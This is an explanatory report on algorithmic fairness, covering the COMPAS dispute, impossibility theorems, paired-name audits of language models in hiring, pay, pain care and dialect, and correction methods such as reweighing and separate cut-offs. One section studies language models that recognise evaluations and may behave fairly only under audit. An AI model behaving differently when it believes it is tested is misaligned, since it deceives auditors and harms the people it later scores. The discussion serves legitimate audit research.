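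Northpointe replied that precision was the right test. Of the defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants were arrested again, so a higher-risk rating meant about the same for both groups. A separate critique by Flores and colleagues argued for calibration, which COMPAS also roughly satisfied. Both sides' figures come from the same table, and ProPublica had published the precision figures too. The two sides disagreed about which figures amounted to bias.

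Chouldechova's identity explains how both could be right. The base rates in the data were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Putting ProPublica's counts into the identity splits the ratio between the two false positive rates, 1.91, into three factors:

$$1.91 = 1.63 \times 0.85 \times 1.38.$$

The difference in base rates multiplies the Black-to-white ratio of false positive rates by 1.63. The difference in precision multiplies it by 0.85, narrowing the gap slightly, because high scores were slightly more accurate for Black defendants. The remaining factor of 1.38 comes from the true positive rates, since COMPAS flagged 72 per cent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and 52 per cent of the white ones. Northpointe could not have equalised both false positive and false negative rates with these base rates and nearly equal precision.

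The gap in false positive rates can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives low-risk defendants the minimum penalty and high-risk defendants the maximum. Among people who won't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the two groups is then the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties, multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If penalties ranged from zero to 12 months, Black defendants who won't reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who won't reoffend.

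Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova found a significant gap at a cut-off of 7 too. Criminal history accounted for part of it. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and 1.72 times after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The exact figures need some caution because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified an important error in the data ProPublica assembled to study reoffending within two years.

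### How much the impossibility results rule out

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few people would insist on. A lender with precision of 70 per cent in one group and 69 per cent in the other has done nothing wrong. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) therefore measures how far a model departs from each condition, on the grounds that a larger imbalance is generally worse.

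Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated this reply by proving that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. But "nearly" allows a wide range, and how wide depends on the case. Suppose the lender insists on a true positive rate of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 30 per cent in both groups. With base rates of 50 and 45 per cent, precision would be 70 and 66 per cent, a difference most people could accept. With base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, precision would be 70 and 37 per cent.

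COMPAS falls in between. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, precision would be 70 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants. Chouldechova shows that allowing even a small difference in precision makes a wide range of error rates possible, and suggests that allowing such a difference may be the best option in some cases. One way to do this is to set a separate cut-off for each group, but a court that did so would be treating defendants differently because of race.

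More accurate predictions also reduce the conflict. If the lender's precision and true positive rate rose from 70 to 95 per cent in both groups, the false positive rate would fall from 30 to 5 per cent in A and from 7.5 to 1.25 per cent in B. The gap would narrow from 22.5 points to less than 4. But defaulters in A would still be four times as likely to get a loan as defaulters in B, so anyone who judges fairness by the ratio would see no improvement.

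Another reply is that nobody needs to satisfy every measure at once, because the measures guard against different harms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives three examples. When a medical screening test leads only to a second look, the main harm is a missed illness, so false negative rates should match across groups. When a judge decides whether to detain someone, a false positive means detaining a person who would not have offended, so false positive rates should match. When a doctor applies one risk score threshold to all patients, the score has to be calibrated, so that it means the same for each of them.

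This works well where people agree on the harm. In the lending example, if the worst outcome is that a good borrower goes without a loan, the groups should be compared by true positive rate, which is already equal. But someone who thinks that bad loans ruin borrowers would compare false positive rates and conclude that the model does more damage in group A, which has the higher approval rate.

Choosing a measure by the harm each error does works less well for bail, because a false positive harms the defendant, while a false negative can harm a future victim. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative does from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much harm as a false positive. The harm also depends on how the score is used. Federal probation officers use a similar score partly to decide who gets help, so a high score can benefit the person scored. Choosing by harm settles the mathematical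 conflict, but the disagreement is then about whose harm counts for more.

A more radical reply is that the base rates may be wrong. The theorems take the recorded outcomes as given, but an arrest is not the same as a crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so without getting caught.

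If police catch one group's offenders more often, the recorded base rates can differ even when behaviour does not. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, and police arrest 75 per cent of the offenders in one and 50 per cent in the other. The recorded base rates would be 30 and 20 per cent. A model that flagged exactly the 400 offenders in each neighbourhood would be perfect, but its precision would appear to be 75 per cent in the heavily policed neighbourhood and 50 per cent in the other. An auditor with only the arrest records would call it biased. A model could also pass every test against the arrest records and still be unfair to people in the heavily policed neighbourhood.

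Lending records can mislead in a similar way. If the lender charged group B higher interest, some of the group's borrowers may have defaulted because of the extra cost, and the lender would have helped to produce the low base rate of repayment it now cites. But a difference in base rates can also be real. People whom banks and employers have shut out for decades may have less savings and may in fact repay less often. In that case, better records would not remove the conflict between measures.

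Error rates, precision and calibration all require a reliable record of who repaid or reoffended. Equal selection rates don't, which is one reason to use them when the records are poor. But in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh (2026) urges auditors to examine the base rates before they enforce equal selection, because if the base rates really differ between groups, equal selection will make the error rates differ too.

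A developer also cannot solve the problem by editing the records until the base rates match. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The result appeared to reach parity on the traditional measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent.

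## Testing language models by changing only the person's identity

A paired test gives a model two inputs that are identical except for a cue to someone's identity, and compares the results. Any systematic difference comes from the cue, so the test doesn't require a reliable record of who repaid a loan or reoffended. Economists developed the method to study employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and those with distinctively white names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The method is much cheaper with language models, since a researcher can send them tens of thousands of pairs.

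### How a paired test works

The researcher first chooses a decision for the model to make. Gao and colleagues told fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether a candidate should go on to a phone interview. Other researchers ask for a score, a salary or a ranking, and the type of answer they ask for can change the test's result.

Next the researcher writes matched inputs. Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex but different names.

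The cue to a person's identity can be a name, a pronoun, a dialect or a plain statement of race or sex. A plain statement is clear, but a model trained to be careful with such topics may respond to it more cautiously. A name is more realistic, but every name also has associations unrelated to race or sex, so researchers who use one name per group can mistake a model's response to "Greg" for its response to white men in general. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each combination of race and sex.

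The researcher then needs to know how often the model changes its answer when nothing in the input changes. Models pick their words partly at random, and some answers vary even when the randomness is set to its minimum. When Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score each pairing of freelancer and project three times, 2.48 per cent of the pairings received different scores. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call this rate the noise floor, and cite a test of six models making clinical decisions in which it ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent. If 10 per cent of a model's answers change when the patient's sex is changed, sex may not be the cause. Random changes go in both directions, though, so they largely cancel out when the gap is averaged over many pairs.

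The last step is to compute that gap and its uncertainty. In an invented test of 10,000 pairs, the model approves only the first name in $b = 420$ pairs and only the second name in $c = 300$. In the other 9,280 pairs it treats both names alike. The gap is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{420-300}{10{,}000} = 1.2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if someone repeated the test with new pairs:

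$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{718.56}}{10{,}000} \approx 0.27 \text{ points}.$$

The 95 per cent interval, about two standard errors either side, runs from 0.7 to 1.7 points and excludes zero.

An analyst who forgot the pairing and treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would miss the gap. With approval rates near 50 per cent, the standard error would be

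$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.71 \text{ points},$$

and the interval would run from −0.2 to 2.6. The larger error reflects differences between strong and weak résumés, which pairing removes because each résumé appears under both names.

Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs with different answers:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{119^2}{720} \approx 19.7.$$

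A value above 3.84 would arise less than 5 per cent of the time if the name made no difference. This assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs for the same job are not, so Gao and colleagues also computed intervals by resampling whole advertisements. Testing many models also raises the risk of a false alarm. With fourteen independent tests at the 5 per cent level and no real gap in any model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51 per cent. A common correction is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by fourteen.

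### Fourteen models and a reversed gap

The table gives the results in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favoured white names or men, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black names or women. "Unclear" means the 95 per cent interval includes zero.

| Model | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (unclear) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
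| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 (unclear) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (unclear) |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 (unclear) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

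GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from 2023 and the only one that favoured white names or men. Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Ten of the twelve later models with a result for sex favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The race gaps in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast and the sex gap in Gemma 4 are among the smallest, and they disappear under the stricter threshold. The row for GPT-oss-120b should be read with some caution, because the model approved 13 per cent of candidates in the race test and 45 per cent in the sex test, although the jobs and profiles were much the same.

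The relative size of a gap in percentage points depends on the overall approval rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 91 per cent of all candidates, so its 2.12-point gap meant only about 2 per cent more approvals for white names, although Black names were rejected about a quarter more often. Gao and colleagues note that this gap exceeds the 1.6 points found in a large field experiment with US employers, but employers call back far fewer people. In the 2004 experiment, a gap of about 3.2 points meant 50 per cent more callbacks for white names. Claude 3 Haiku approved about 28 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men, so men's approval rate was 0.79 times women's, just below the four-fifths threshold.

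Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text, first pushed models past neutrality and later brought them back. OpenAI's models fit this account, with race gaps of +2.12 in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026, but the evidence is thin because GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from the earlier generation. They also report that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, as would be expected if the two preferences had a common cause. The correlation is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, but roughly zero without GPT-3.5 Turbo.

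*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested the effect of post-training more directly by comparing ten models with their own earlier versions, which had only learned to predict text. Each model chose between two applicants for a job. On average, post-training shifted choices towards Black and female applicants by 1.1 to 1.5 points, but two models accounted for nearly all of the shift for race. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 had favoured white applicants by 7.1 and 6.5 points before post-training, and were close to neutral afterwards. The average shift for race in the other eight was near zero. At least for race, post-training in these models seems to have removed an existing bias more than it created a new one.

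### Why audits reach different verdicts

A model can favour women in one answer and men in another. For *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo gave seven models the same 120 résumés under different names and pronouns. Across the models, women were 14.46 per cent more likely to get the job, but five of the seven offered them less money. Averaged over industries, the pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. The researchers asked about hiring and pay in separate conversations, so the hiring decision could not have affected the pay offer. The work began as a 2024 thesis and covers models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

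Keita and colleagues also found that language models estimated higher salaries for men. They wrote 2,484 résumés in twelve versions each and asked five models to estimate a salary, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by $756 to $2,715, or 0.98 to 2.82 per cent.

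Part of that gap came from wording, because the male versions contained adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions adjectives such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 300 résumés, in which they swapped the names, titles and pronouns separately from the descriptions. The more "male" descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations of four models and two roles, while a male name, title and pronoun raised it in only four. A paired test that changes several things at once can be realistic, since people do describe men and women differently, but it doesn't show that the whole gap is due to sex.

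The form of the model's answer also affects what a test can detect. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed or added qualifications in 210 résumés and checked whether four models' assessments changed. One model, MiniMax-M3, lowered a software engineer's average score from 72 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, but it still shortlisted the résumé every time. A test that records only yes-or-no decisions can therefore miss a penalty for a name.

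Roy and colleagues then compared Indian surnames from officially disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames, and found no significant overall difference in scores, but individual cases varied widely. GPT-oss-120b gave the same résumé 85 under the names Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy. After the researchers removed two qualifications, it gave Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78. Other differences favoured the disadvantaged group. Examples picked out after the fact are poor evidence of bias against a group, but a 23-point gap can still harm a candidate even if the differences average out to zero.

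When models compare candidates side by side, the order of the list affects their choices. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it was listed second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it was listed first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found the opposite preference in five other models, where being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places in a ranking of four. This effect was about twice as large as the largest effect of race measured on the same rankings, although the difference between the two was not statistically clear. If an audit always listed the white candidate first, this effect of position would appear in its results as racial bias.

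Vohra and Ravikiran's test is the most useful one here for judging recent models. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models: Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model rated applicants from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was within about half a point of zero. Gao and colleagues' audit included only one of these models, Qwen3.5-397B, and found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 points. Vohra and Ravikiran pooled the results from their five models, so they could easily have missed a gap of that size in one of them.

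A finding of "no gap" also depends on how small a gap the test could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial gaps to the rankings. Their analysis measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. Their ratings on the five-point scale still favoured Black applicants in hiring by 0.047 points, a difference too small to matter much to one applicant and too uncertain to count as established.

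In medicine, Young and Matthews found no detectable bias in most of what they measured. They gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain and varied the patients' race and sex, sometimes stating them and sometimes only implying them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Ratings of pain severity were nearly identical between groups. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, and the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 points. Differences between models were far larger than differences between groups. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6 per cent of one configuration's answers and 93 per cent of another's, so a hospital's choice of model could affect a patient's treatment much more than the patient's race.

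The rest of the input can reverse which group a model favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models favoured non-white candidates when a job advertisement used inclusive language, and white candidates when it used phrases about cultural fit. Gao and colleagues gave their models only the firm, the job title, the place and the date, so their results may not hold when an employer pastes in a full advertisement with a paragraph on diversity or "our culture".

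### When every model rejects the same applicant

When employers use different models, an applicant whom one model unfairly rejects has a good chance with the next if the models' mistakes are unrelated, but is rejected everywhere if they all make the same mistakes. Auditing one model at a time can't show which of these happens. Bone and colleagues measured this by having ten models choose between the same pairs of applicants in 76 occupations. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time.

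Each applicant had an even chance of being better than the rival. If each model had chosen at random, at least nine would have rejected the same applicant about 1 per cent of the time. If the models had always agreed, the figure would have been 50 per cent. The actual figure was 5.6 per cent before post-training and 17.3 per cent after.

Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. Skills, job titles and degrees explained 9.3 per cent of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5 per cent afterwards. An applicant whom every model rejects because a rival is better qualified has no grounds to claim discrimination.

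Bone and colleagues found a different pattern for age, which they signalled by year of graduation. Models excluded the same applicant 20.1 per cent of the time when presented as 45 to 58 years old and 14.5 per cent when presented as 22 to 35. Every post-trained model favoured the younger version, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. In the Olmo model, whose developer publishes its intermediate stages, the penalty for older applicants grew during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in picking qualified applicants, so a developer can't simply skip it.

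The experiment probably overstates how often a real applicant would be rejected by every employer, because all ten models considered the same vacancy and the same rival. Someone who applies to ten employers faces ten sets of rivals and will be the strongest candidate for some of the jobs. But the age penalty would still apply at each employer, and an auditor who checked only for race and sex discrimination would miss it.

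An auditor who only asked the models for their opinions would also miss the penalty. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, in twelve languages, whether they agreed with mirrored statements about older and younger workers, and all ten favoured older workers. The two studies used different models, so they do not prove that the same model favours older workers when asked and then turns them down. But the contrast is a good reason not to accept a model's stated views as evidence of how it will treat applicants.

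### Stereotype questions, word associations and dialect

The best-known set of stereotype questions is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A typical item describes two people but leaves out the fact needed to answer the question. For example, a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old are at a bank, and the model is asked which of them had trouble with the app. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Another version supplies the missing fact, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype, to test whether the model's answer follows it.

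For the questions without enough information, the bias score multiplies the share of wrong answers by how far those answers lean towards the stereotype. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, follows the stereotype in 8 and goes against it in 2, its score is

$$(1 - 0.9) \times \left(2 \times \frac{8}{10} - 1\right) = 0.06,$$

where 0 means no lean and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype.

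BBQ is cheap to run and anyone can repeat it, but a good score can't replace a paired test. A model can answer every incomplete question correctly by learning to say "can't tell", which isn't an option when an employer asks for a score or a salary. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which bias was negligible in answers to benchmark questions and most pronounced in advice on what salary to ask for.

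Word-association tests can detect stereotypes that a model doesn't state openly. A researcher gives the model a man's name, a woman's name and a list of words such as "office" and "kitchen", and asks it to put one of the names next to each word. Bai and colleagues (2025) used such a test on models that appear unbiased when asked directly, and still found associations that match common stereotypes. They also found stereotyped choices when the models compared two candidates. The weakness of the word test is that its results may not carry over to decisions. A model may pair "kitchen" with a woman's name because the task calls for a guess and provides no other information, yet not use that association when it has a full résumé. Comparing candidates is closer to what an employer would do, so it is better evidence of how a model would affect hiring.

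Dialect tests change how a person writes without mentioning race. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed models pairs of tweets with similar meanings, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like. The models linked African American English with more negative traits, such as laziness, and with less prestigious jobs. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the same models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when the prompt named African Americans explicitly, and the contrast was especially sharp in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had undergone preference training. That training may have suppressed only the stereotypes that models express when race is named.

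The paper also cites evidence that the reward models used in that training, which score candidate answers in place of human raters, tend to prefer standard English to African American English. Preference training could therefore add to the problem.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) retested the finding on Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on twelve traits, from 1 to 5. They again rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, less polite and less articulate, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together. It grew further when the prompt named the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues, whose results this seems to contradict, had named a race instead, and training that discourages insults to Black people may not cover insults to a dialect.

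Calling a casual tweet less "sophisticated", as these ratings do, is not the same as rejecting its writer for a job. The standard versions were also translations by paid workers, who may have tidied up the tone as well as the grammar. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) gives some support to the general lesson about indirect cues in a more practical setting. It tested models that grade call-centre staff. Changing a worker's name to suggest another ethnicity reversed 6.02 per cent of the judgments, and adding cultural cues reversed 9.71 per cent. Both figures include any answers that would have changed on an exact repeat, so the increase is more informative than either figure alone.

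### System cards, and models that recognise a test

Developers publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. One of Anthropic's cards has a section on BBQ, alongside tests of political even-handedness and of answers about elections. Readers can use BBQ scores to compare one release with the next, but the scores have the limits described above. A buyer who wants to use a model to screen applicants would still need a paired test on that task.

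Developers also warn that a model may notice when someone is testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider this absence alongside evidence that the model recognises evaluations. The warning concerns tests for misbehaviour, but the same problem could affect tests for discrimination, since a model that treats people equally only during an audit would pass it and discriminate afterwards.

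Models can certainly recognise many tests, but how often they do is harder to establish because the answer depends on the method. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) mixed test conversations with ordinary ones, and found that changing which model had written the ordinary ones could alter the ranking of the most test-aware models. Vohra and Ravikiran asked their five models what a request had been for. When the request showed one application under four names, 89 per cent of the time the models said without prompting that it was a fairness or bias test, and they gave all four candidates the same rank every time.

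Equal ranks can't show whether the models were concealing a preference because they had detected a test, since equal ranks are also the correct answer for identical applications. The models gave equal ranks every time even when the four applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and their responses called that a bias test just as often. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality and rotating the names among them. The models' responses then mentioned a fairness test unprompted only 2 per cent of the time, and still showed no detectable racial gap. An earlier experiment on charitable aid, by Lukk (2026), had found gaps several times larger in disguised tests than in obvious ones.

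There is better evidence from another kind of task that models answer differently when they recognize a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied whether models' own values influenced their answers about bets involving donations. Adding a sentence telling the model it was being evaluated greatly reduced the bias in almost every model. The experiment changed nothing else, so the sentence caused the reduction. However, the bias concerned the models' values, not anyone's race or sex.

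A researcher could run the same experiment on discrimination by adding the sentence to half the requests in a paired test of résumés. If the gap shrank in that half, obvious tests would be underestimating discrimination. Until someone does this on current models, a disguised test in the format the employer will use is safer than an obvious one.

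## Correcting models that score or rank people

A developer who finds a gap between groups can try to close it by changing the training data, the training procedure or the rule that turns scores into decisions. Each approach requires data on people's protected traits to measure the gap. Some methods also use the trait in decisions about individual applicants, which may count as disparate treatment under US law.

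The lending example can show how the methods work if we assume, unrealistically, that the lender has complete records for the same 2,000 people, including whether those it rejected would have repaid.

### Reweighing the training data

Ordinary training counts every mistake equally. Reweighing makes some records count for more, and Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record the weight

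$$w = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group, outcome})}.$$

A record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Half the applicants belong to group B and 35 per cent of all applicants would repay, so if group and repayment were unrelated, applicants in B who would repay would make up 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 of the records. They actually make up 0.1, so each gets a weight of 0.175 / 0.1 = 1.75.

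| Record | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 500 | 0.7 | 350 |
| Group A, would default | 500 | 1.3 | 650 |
| Group B, would repay | 200 | 1.75 | 350 |
| Group B, would default | 800 | 0.8125 | 650 |

In the weighted data, 35 per cent of each group repays, so group membership no longer predicts repayment. In training, a mistake about a good borrower in B now counts 2.5 times as much as a mistake about one in A.

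How well reweighing works depends on the other inputs. The lender in the earlier example used only the applicant's district, which helped predict approval only because it revealed the applicant's group. Reweighing those records gives both districts a score of 45 per cent, which removes the gap.

But suppose the only input is whether an applicant has ever missed a bill, and the original lending model approved exactly those who never had. Reweighing then lowers the predicted chance of repaying from 70 to 67 per cent for people who have never missed a bill, and raises it from 16 to 17 per cent for everyone else. A lender with a cut-off of 50 per cent would still approve half of group A and a fifth of group B, because missed bills predict repayment within each group and reweighing doesn't change that.

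Kamiran and Calders also tried duplicating or dropping the borderline records. On US census data, one of their models predicted a high income for men 17.9 percentage points more often than for women. Deleting sex from the data barely changed the gap, but the resampling reduced it to 0.1 points.

Both methods use the protected trait only in training, so the lender doesn't need to know a new applicant's group. But if group B's true repayment rate is 20 per cent, a model trained as though it were 35 per cent will tend to overestimate the group's chances of repaying. Small subgroups are another problem. If a subgroup of 50 people contains two who would repay, each of them gets a weight of 8.75, and the model may learn whatever is peculiar to those two.

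Correcting for one trait at a time can also hide a gap between subgroups. A lender could approve 60 per cent of the women in group A and of the men in group B, but 20 per cent of the men in A and of the women in B. If the four subgroups are equally large, the approval rate is 40 per cent for each group and each sex, although women in B are approved a third as often as women in A.

### Training with a fairness constraint

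A developer can instead make fairness a condition of training. For equal selection rates, the problem is

$$\min_Q \ \text{err}(Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |P(D=1 \mid G=g) - P(D=1)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for each group } g,$$

where $Q$ is the model, $\text{err}(Q)$ is its share of wrong decisions and $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted difference from the overall selection rate. The lender's model approves 35 per cent of applicants overall, so each group is 15 points away from that rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the groups' rates could differ by at most 4 points.

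Most training software can't handle such a condition directly. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, therefore reduce the problem to a series of ordinary training runs in which some mistakes count more than others. The procedure trains a model, measures the gap, then penalizes approvals in the group with the higher rate and rewards approvals in the other group. It keeps retraining the model and adjusting the penalties and rewards until changing either the model or these adjustments would bring little further improvement. The lender ends up with a collection of models and picks one at random for each applicant.

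Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and the procedure sets the charge for group A and the discount for group B at 0.1. If an applicant in A has a chance $s$ of repaying, approval is worthwhile when

$$(1-s) + 0.1 < s,$$

so the applicant needs a chance above 55 per cent. In B, 45 per cent is enough.

The finished model can work without data on an applicant's group, but the correction then has to rely on proxies. If district is the only proxy and the population figures are the same as in the earlier example, the average charge in the north is 0.06 and the required chance is 53 per cent, compared with 47 per cent in the south. The correction is meant to help B, but it also helps members of A who live in the south and makes it harder for members of B who live in the north to get a loan.

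Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on data about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. It generally matched or beat the alternatives, including reweighing, which often left a substantial gap between groups. But two identical applicants can get different answers because the lender picked different models for them. A developer can avoid this by trying many penalties to find a single good model, but this becomes impractical with several groups. The method also can't enforce equal precision or calibration, because those measures depend on whom the model approves.

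Its guarantee is also weaker for small groups. For most types of model, the uncertainty about a group's selection rate shrinks with the square root of the number of records for that group, so it is ten times larger for a group with 100 records than for one with 10,000.

Adversarial training uses a second model, the adversary, which tries to guess each person's group from the first model's score. The first model is trained to minimise

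$$\text{prediction error} - \alpha \times \text{adversary's error},$$

where $\alpha$ controls how much weight fairness gets. If the scores contained no information about group, the adversary could do no better than someone who had never seen them. The method needs the trait only in training. Its weakness is that the adversary may simply be bad at guessing, in which case a better model could still recover the group from the same scores.

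Evidence from practice is limited. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and others involved in US lending. One engineer, whose firm had adopted adversarial networks, called them "way more impactful" than the industry's usual method of removing one input at a time, but no published figures support that judgment.

### Setting separate cut-offs after training

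A lender can also keep the model unchanged and set a different cut-off for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). To equalise true positive rates, the lender lowers one group's cut-off until the same share of borrowers who would repay passes in both groups. The lender needs past scores, outcomes and group membership to set the cut-offs, and must know every new applicant's group to apply them.

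Equalised odds requires groups to have equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, which can be impossible with one fixed cut-off per group. Hardt and colleagues solve this by making some decisions at random. The lender could raise group B's false positive rate to group A's, without changing B's true positive rate, by approving a random 25.2 per cent of the B applicants it had rejected and rejecting a random 10.8 per cent of those it had approved.

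This makes decisions about B as unreliable as decisions about A, which seems perverse. Hardt and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the lender bears the cost of its poor predictions and so has a reason to improve them.

When base rates differ, equal selection rates force a lender to make errors even if its model predicts repayment perfectly. If the lender approves half of group B, it makes 500 loans to a group in which only 200 people would repay, so precision there can't exceed 40 per cent. If it instead approves 20 per cent of each group, it turns away at least 300 people in A who would repay. When Hardt and colleagues applied the rules to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, a lender kept 92.8 per cent of the maximum profit under equal true positive rates and 69.8 per cent under equal selection rates.

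Cut-offs that suit one population can fail in another. Suppose an advertising campaign attracts riskier applicants from group B, and the share of them who would repay falls from 20 to 10 per cent. If the model still approves 70 per cent of good borrowers and 7.5 per cent of defaulters, precision in B drops from 70 to about 51 per cent. The two groups no longer have equal precision, even though the cut-offs haven't changed. Corrections made before or during training can fail in the same way. This might help explain why pymetrics' hiring models still failed the four-fifths rule in some positions after the company had corrected them.

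Separate cut-offs are also the clearest case of using a protected trait in an individual decision. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

Whether such a correction is fair depends on facts that may be missing from the statistics. Hardt and colleagues describe one case in which the most accurate score uses race, or a proxy such as the language spoken at home, to predict repayment. Equalising the odds removes that use of race. In another, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between racial groups, and equalising the odds means adjusting the score by race, which they call "corrective discrimination". They prove that the two cases can produce exactly the same scores, outcomes and group differences, so an auditor couldn't tell from those figures alone which correction the lender was making.

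### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

In a US disparate impact case, the person suing first shows that a practice harms one group more than another. The company can reply that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The person suing can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which would meet the same need with less harm.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that companies should have to look for such alternatives themselves, since people suing rarely have the data or expertise. The argument relies on the fact that two models can be equally accurate and make their mistakes about different people. The lender might find this alternative to its original model:

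| | Original, A | Original, B | Alternative, A | Alternative, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 350 | 140 | 300 | 160 |
| Approved, would default | 150 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Wrong decisions | 300 | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 40% | 24% |

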